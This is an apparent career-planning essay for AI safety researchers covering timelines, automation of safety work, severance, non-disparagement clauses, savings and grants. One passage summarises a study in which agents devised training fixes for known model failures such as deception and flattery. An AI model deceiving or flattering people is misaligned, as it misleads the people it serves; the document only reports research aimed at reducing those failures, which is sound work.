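80,000 Hours' *Making your plan and putting it into action* recommends that people who remain very uncertain build transferable career capital, meaning skills, connections and credentials that are useful in many jobs. It contrasts this with merely keeping options open, and suggests that joining a start-up could be better than joining a large consultancy. By this reasoning, an unstable employer can be the more prudent choice if people learn more there.

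Most people who take ambitious advice will end up in their fallback. If plan A has a one-in-five chance of success, four out of five people will need plan B or Z, so those plans deserve more thought than a line or two in a workbook. The argument about helping 1,000 people also depends on the person being able to fail and try again.

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects conflicting views on career risk. Some contributors think talented young people are probably too risk-averse from an altruistic point of view. Others stress that money matters and advise building savings first, and one thinks the answer depends on whether a person wants influence in "the halls of power".

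The case for stability is strongest for people with dependants, since a parent has to pay the rent even when a job that was a good bet on average falls through. Insecurity also uses up working time before a job ends, as Abram Demski found in the months before his team left MIRI. And someone who burns out and leaves the field at 30 may give up decades of useful work, so even someone who cares only about impact has a reason to want a steady income.

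An employer that looks stable may not be. The Future of Humanity Institute closed even though it belonged to one of the oldest universities in the world. A researcher who waits for a permanent post or a year's savings may also miss the period when their work would have mattered most.

### If advanced AI is only a few years away

Some people think long-term career building matters much less now because AI could transform the world before it pays off. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in May 2026, Benjamin Todd described three possible futures. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and reach AGI around 2028 to 2030. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop improving and progress stalls, possibly for decades.

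One view is that people should act as if AI will progress as fast as it plausibly could. The world would be least prepared for that, so each person working on safety would make more difference. If progress turns out to be slower, people can still change their plans.

The opposing view is that many people can do very little in so short a time. A student who has just started college might not graduate before AGI arrives. Todd said someone who had spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. He advised most people not to plan as if it were "three years or nothing". He thought younger people should usually plan for the middle future, and that established people, who have less to gain from further training, could concentrate on the fastest one.

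To compare the two views, suppose a person can either start work now or study for four years and become five times as effective. If AI makes their work irrelevant before they finish, the studying was wasted. Studying is better unless the chance of this is above 80%. If work done now counts three times as much when AI advances that quickly, because so few people are ready for it, the threshold drops to 57%. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out how much a person learns by working. But someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI within four years can't conclude from that alone that training is pointless.

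Job security still matters to someone who believes the next three years are decisive. An eight-month job search would take up 22% of that period, compared with about 2% of a thirty-year career. That person should care a great deal about being out of work during those three years, but very little about whether a job lasts into year five.

### How AI is changing the demand for safety staff

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's study of itself, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six times as many hours as the staff did. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for research teams. Hiring managers at Anthropic now emphasize autonomy and judgment more, and technical expertise and implementation less.

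Junior staff have been affected most. Their share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and their share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to figures quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). But the company tripled in size, so if its technical teams grew at the same rate, the number of junior technical staff roughly doubled.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers told the Guardian they doubted the study's motives and framing. Anthropic sells the agents whose usefulness the study described, and it was about to sell shares. A fast-growing company might also want more experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. However, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said in an April survey that they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*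 (2026), so AI probably explains at least part of the change in hiring.

Those figures cover all technical staff. In late 2025, Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about safety work. They expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work and more people with good research judgment. Many organisations already had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, so they hired only people who needed little supervision.

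David Africa, a researcher at UK AISI, gave a shorter timescale in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026). Africa predicted that within 6 to 12 months AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical tasks, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model, and advised against hiring or funding people mainly for such work. Africa also expected senior researchers with good judgment to become much more valuable.

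*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports the first part of this forecast. In its experiment, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce each of ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and tested them on a model. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

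Eight hours is short for a research project. The agents also had a score to improve, whereas researchers often haven't yet worked out what to measure. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues in *Three types of automated alignment work* that designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of an experiment and has more in common with conceptual research than with the rest of experimental work.

Theorists may not be safe, though. Africa expected AI to automate well-defined mathematical work perhaps 6 to 12 months later than experimental work, and gave 37.5% as the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A theorist whose main skill is proving theorems may now be more exposed to automation than one who is good at judging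 which theorems would matter.

Overall demand still seems to be growing. InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports LinkedIn's finding that AI safety vacancies rose by 91% in a year, though that figure includes jobs such as enforcing child-protection rules. MATS advertised in August for a recruiting lead to help it double its team. Todd said METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter. He argued that partial automation often makes the remaining human work more valuable, because that work becomes the bottleneck.

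The number of applicants is growing too. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice McAleese's estimate of the whole field's staff a year earlier. Not all of them will want full-time safety jobs, but a junior researcher who loses a post will be competing with many of them.

Jobs may not grow as fast as funding, either. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a proposal by a member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a project that grows through three grants. The first is for $5 million, including $2 million for salaries and overheads. The last is for $108 million, with $8 million for salaries and overheads and $100 million for computing power and automated labour. Spending on salaries and overheads quadruples, but its share of the grant falls from 40% to 7%.

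For a junior applicant, these changes mostly affect the length of the next search. If automation doubled a tester's search to eight months, the testing job in the earlier example would lead to more unpaid time than the theory job. Applicants can't control that, but they can ask each employer how much of the job is running other people's experiments and how soon they could help decide which ones to run. A job that teaches research judgment may be a better choice than a slightly safer one that teaches only execution.

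## What can safety staff do to limit the cost of losing a job?

Most ways to soften a job loss are available only before it happens. Staff can negotiate severance when they receive an offer and save while they are earning a salary.

### Questions to ask before accepting

The best time to ask an employer awkward questions is after it makes an offer, when it has chosen its candidate and the candidate hasn't yet given anything up. Asking takes about an hour. There seems to be no research on whether the answers predict closures, so these questions come from past cases in which staff would have been glad to know the answers.

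| Employer | Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Which decisions depend on this team's results? | "We can't release a model until the team has tested it" | "They advise anyone who asks" |
| AI company | What happened to the last safety team you closed or merged? | Details of people's new jobs, and a former member to talk to | "That was before my time" |
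| AI company | Who can block a paper, and how many did they block last year? | A research lead, with a deadline and a number | The communications team, case by case |
| Nonprofit | How long could you pay everyone if your largest donor left? | "Fourteen months, and staff see the figure every quarter" | "Our donors are very committed" |
| Nonprofit | How much of your income comes from that donor, and when does the grant end? | 40%, with two years left | 80%, with renewal due in spring |
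| Nonprofit | What would make you drop this research? | A result that would change the leaders' minds, and a review date | "We'd never do that" |
| Government institute | Who could close the institute or stop it publishing? | The legislature could close it, and the director decides on publication | An adviser outside the institute could do either |
| Government institute | How long does the post last, and when does probation end? | Four years, with one year of probation | One year, renewable if the budget allows |

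Asking whether an employer might drop the research matters even at a nonprofit with plenty of money. MIRI, for example, had about two years of reserves when it parted with its theorists.

An honest answer can also stop being true within months, as MIRI's theorists found, so it is better for applicants to ask for things they can check. American charities' tax returns are public and show their income and net assets, though often a year or more late. Former members of a closed team can say how long they took to find work, which the manager hiring for the replacement team may not know.

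### Notice, severance and the right to return

Since the law guarantees little severance, an applicant has to get it into the contract. A large AI company can easily afford three months' pay for a few researchers. For the ten-person nonprofit in the earlier example, promising the same to all ten employees could cost up to $375,000, a third of its reserves. The promise is worth much less if the director plans to spend those reserves on keeping the organisation open, so an applicant should ask whether the board has set the money aside.

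Long notice periods can work against the employee. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that stop some DeepMind staff from joining rivals for six months to a year after they leave. Some senior researchers spend a full year on paid "garden leave". A Google spokesperson called the contracts standard and said the company uses noncompetes selectively. British law allows noncompetes if they are reasonable, but California's courts won't enforce them. Garden leave protects employees' income, but they may lose an offer because few employers want to wait a year. Applicants can ask whether the restriction applies after a redundancy, and whether it covers nonprofits and government institutes.

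A right to return to an old post is probably the strongest protection a contract can give, for the few who can get it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in June 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. He said in his post *OpenAI!* that he would be away for one year, which later became two. He explains in *Openness on OpenAI* that his leave was nearly over when the company split up his team, Superalignment. World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* lists him as holding a chair at Texas after those two years, so the end of his team didn't leave him without a job.

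Aaronson is only one example, and as a well-known professor he had more bargaining power than a postdoc would. Anyone else who negotiates leave should get the return date, post and salary in writing, and ask what happens if their department reorganises while they are away. The main drawback is that the leave may end halfway through a project.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People usually first see an exit agreement when they leave, but the employer's leverage may come from a document they signed much earlier. In 2024, OpenAI told resigning employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity, which they had already earned (OpenAI, 2024). This condition came from the agreements under which OpenAI had granted the equity. Employees who signed the release received nothing else in return.

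In return, employees promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyer, tax adviser and immediate family, and they gave up most legal claims against the company. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Employees could still give information to government agencies.

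According to a Vox report quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

OpenAI dropped the clause after the Vox report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company promised not to cancel any vested equity and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Those with mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise them, stayed bound for longer.

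These clauses can also interfere with a person's next job. Beth Barnes, who once worked at OpenAI, now leads METR, which tests OpenAI's models and needs its leader to be free to criticise them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a list of former employees who might still be bound, notes that she reported being released in 2024.

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements until mid-2024, when it began removing them. One of its co-founders said it had never tied them to vested equity. That is a big difference, because someone who refuses to sign such an agreement gives up a few months' severance but keeps the shares they have already earned.

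Before accepting a job, applicants should check the equity documents for any condition on vested shares and ask to see the standard exit agreement. Paying a lawyer to read both is worthwhile if the shares could be worth more than the salary. Someone who is already leaving should ask for more time before signing. OpenAI reportedly gave some people as little as a week, but extended the deadline when they objected.

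### How much to save

80,000 Hours' *Why even our readers should save enough to live for 6-24 months* recommends a personal runway, meaning savings to live on without a salary. It adds that the money can also help with illness or a family emergency, and becomes retirement savings if nothing goes wrong. This is advice from experienced people, and a range of 6-24 months is too wide to be much use without a calculation.

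Start with the monthly gap, which is what the household spends minus any income that would continue. Then choose a length of job search to plan for. The average is too short, because many searches take longer. Twice the average seems reasonable for someone without dependants, and three times for someone with children, who can't easily move in with friends. (These multiples are a judgement.) Finally, subtract the number of months that severance would cover:

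Months to save = months of search to plan for − (severance after tax ÷ monthly gap)

Suppose a model tester and a theorist each take home $10,000 a month, and the tester expects a job search to take four months on average, while the theorist expects eight.

| Person | Search to plan for | Monthly gap | Severance after tax | Months to save | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | 8 months | $5,000 | $10,000 | 6 | $30,000 |
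| Tester with three months' severance | 8 months | $5,000 | $30,000 | 2 | $10,000 |
| Theorist | 16 months | $5,000 | $10,000 | 14 | $70,000 |
| Tester with two children, only earner | 12 months | $9,000 | $10,000 | 11 | $98,000 |
| The same, with a partner who brings home $4,000 | 12 months | $5,000 | $10,000 | 10 | $50,000 |

American staff can also budget for health insurance. Under OpenAI's 2024 letter, cover ended at the end of the month in which a person left, and they could then continue it at their own expense.

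The best data on how extra cash affects job seekers comes from Austria, where workers used to qualify for severance after three years in a job. In a 2007 study, David Card, Raj Chetty and Andrea Weber compared people just above and just below that threshold. A payment of two months' salary lowered the rate at which people found jobs by 8% to 12%, but their new jobs were hardly any better. So savings seem to give people more time to search but may not lead to higher pay. Safety staff might use the time to hold out for a job in the field, a benefit that wage data wouldn't capture.

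Savings also make it easier to accept a low salary. *Having a savings target seems important. (Not financial advice.)* argues that people on high salaries could save so they can take important but badly paid jobs later, and that by default they don't.

Some people would rather donate their spare money than save it, and apply for a grant if they lose their job. This works when funders have enough money, but after FTX failed, many people needed help at the same time and the remaining funders raised their standards.

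A more serious objection is that saving is easier for the well paid. The tester with no dependants can save $5,000 a month and reach the target in six months. The parent who is the only earner has $1,000 left each month and would need more than eight years to save $98,000. For that parent, it makes more sense to bargain for severance or choose work where a new job is quick to find. Two extra months of severance would replace $20,000 of savings.

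### Work and contacts that carry over

A new employer or funder needs a way to judge what a person can do. BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, a programme for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, asks applicants for links to their strongest relevant work and evidence of what they have done recently. This shows what one funder looks for, but not how much each extra paper helps.

People who do confidential work have a harder time showing new employers what they have done. They can ask their manager to approve a short public description of each project, or publish a testing method without the results. Colleagues who have moved elsewhere can vouch for the quality of the work without describing its contents. It's best to arrange this early, because the manager who knows the work may leave too.

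The pressure to produce visible work can distort research. Someone worried about their next job may choose three quick papers over a difficult question that needs two years, or publish something that would be safer kept private. One way to limit this is to publish by-products of the main project, such as a dataset or an account of a method that failed, without letting the need for publications affect the choice of project.

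Contacts in another sector are useful because one shock can hit a whole sector at once. *A Causal Test of the Strength of Weak Ties* (Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) analysed experiments in which LinkedIn randomly varied the connections it suggested to more than 20 million people, and found that moderately weak connections helped people change jobs more than close ones did. The study covered workers of all kinds, but it suggests that a company researcher may benefit more from several acquaintances at nonprofits and government institutes than from another close friend on the same team.

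Contact with people outside the company can also put a job at risk. In October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and two other researchers over the handling of sensitive information. According to ABC News, Korbak said in a post on X that the company told him it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He also said that talking to METR was his job. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered the researchers' public letter with an internal memo and a statement.

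Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, but the company's rules leave little room for informal sharing. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026) lets staff report concerns to outside authorities without telling the company first, but the authorities it lists are government bodies, which METR is not. The company treats unauthorised disclosure to any other third party as misconduct, and its confidentiality agreements still bind former employees. Staff who work with outside groups should therefore get written approval that names the recipient and the kind of material, even when the conversations are part of their job.

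Staff can also spend too much time preparing for a job loss. Half a day a week of side projects and networking takes 1.2 months a year. If the chance of losing the job is 6% a year and this effort would shorten a search by three months, it saves an average of only 0.18 months a year. Even at a 30% risk, it saves 0.9 months. The effort is worthwhile only if it also improves the person's current work, or if a long search would do them unusual harm. An hour a week takes only about 0.3 months a year and is probably enough to stay in touch with a few people elsewhere.

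Learning an unrelated skill as insurance against losing a job is usually a poor use of time. Safety staff are better off choosing tasks in their current job that other employers also need done. For example, a theorist could help design one experiment a year, and a tester could help decide which dangers to test for.

### Early signs that a team may close

The documented cases include some useful warnings and some false alarms.

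| Sign | Case | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The host freezes hiring and fundraising | Future of Humanity Institute, 2020 | The university closed it more than three years later |
| The leader stops work, and compute requests fail more often | Superalignment, November 2023 | OpenAI disbanded the team six months later |
| Leaders adopt a strategy centred on other work | MIRI, January 2024 | The theory team left within six months |
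| The employer moves most of the team elsewhere | Microsoft's ethics and society team, October 2022 | Microsoft laid off the rest five months later |
| The head of the team moves to other work | Preparedness, July 2024 | The team continued for at least two years |
| A minister renames the body and narrows its remit | UK AISI, February 2025 | It hired more people and kept its funding |

Some losses come without any of these signs. The Future Fund's staff resigned only a day before FTX filed for bankruptcy.

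An example with invented numbers shows how strongly to react to a warning sign. Suppose 20% of teams close each year, and the sign appears before 60% of closures but also at 20% of the teams that carry on. A team's chance of closing is then 43% if the sign appears (0.12 ÷ 0.28) and 11% if it doesn't. So a sign can double the estimated risk and still be a false alarm more than half the time.

Resigning at the first sign that a job is at risk would usually be a mistake, but small precautions make sense. A researcher can finish the part of a project that they could publish on its own, talk to two or three other employers, and put off buying a house. They can also ask their manager whether the team has a budget for next year. Several signs together, such as a departing leader and a hiring freeze, justify applying for jobs.

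### Money and work after a loss

In the first few weeks, someone who has lost a job should find out when their health insurance ends, apply for any unemployment benefits, and have a lawyer read the exit agreement before signing it. In the United States, people on an H-1B work visa generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A research grant doesn't usually provide a sponsor. BlueDot, for instance, states that its grants create no employment relationship.

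Several programmes can pay for part of the gap, although some of them mainly serve people who are new to the field.

| Programme | What it offers | How long it takes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About two weeks | Full-time work on a transition |
| BlueDot's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Varies | A smaller project or period of exploration |
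| Foresight Institute | Typically $10,000 to more than $300,000 | Within eight weeks of a quarterly deadline | A specific project |
| Coefficient Giving | Funding for career changes, for example for three months or a year | Varies | Work on global catastrophic risks |
| Pivotal's research fellowship | Nine weeks in London in early 2026, with possible extensions | Fixed dates | A competitive application |

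BlueDot has the shortest published timescale of these. By November 2026 it had awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000, which would cover the single tester's spending for a year before tax. Applicants don't have to show financial need, but they need a plan and some recent work. BlueDot can't send money to people in some countries, including China and India. Recipients can't hold a job, even part-time, during the grant, and they must return any unspent money if they find full-time work. The number of grants shows that the money is available, but not how often the grants lead to a job.

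Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* is open to individuals, and its next listed deadline is December 31. Applicants who meet it could expect a decision by late February 2027, but anyone who misses it could wait until late May for one. Coefficient Giving suggests that its career funding could suit a professor who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore technical safety or governance, which could help an academic try a new sector without giving up a permanent post.

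Fellowships offer mentors and colleagues as well as money, but they run on fixed dates. Pivotal closed applications for its February 2026 programme on November 30, 2025, so someone who lost a job that December would have been too late to apply. In an advertisement carried by Harvard FAS career services, Pivotal reported that 70% of fellows in its latest cohort who applied for an extension got funding for up to six more months. That figure covers only people who had already won a place and completed the programme, and fellows who expected a rejection may not have applied.

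Independent research lets people stay in the field and choose their own questions. It suits those who already have a project and collaborators, such as a team that leaves an employer together. Working alone is harder because researchers have to find their own computing power and feedback, and applying for the next grant takes time away from research.

Moving to another sector can be quicker than waiting for a similar post. An engineer who tests models could work for a company, a nonprofit or a government institute. Tom Cunningham moved from OpenAI's economics team to METR, a nonprofit. A move from a company to a nonprofit may mean a large pay cut, so savings are useful even after someone finds a new job.

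People without savings may have to take whatever job pays the rent. They can still apply for other jobs in the evenings, and a Rapid Grant may later fund a few weeks for them to finish a project that shows what they can do.
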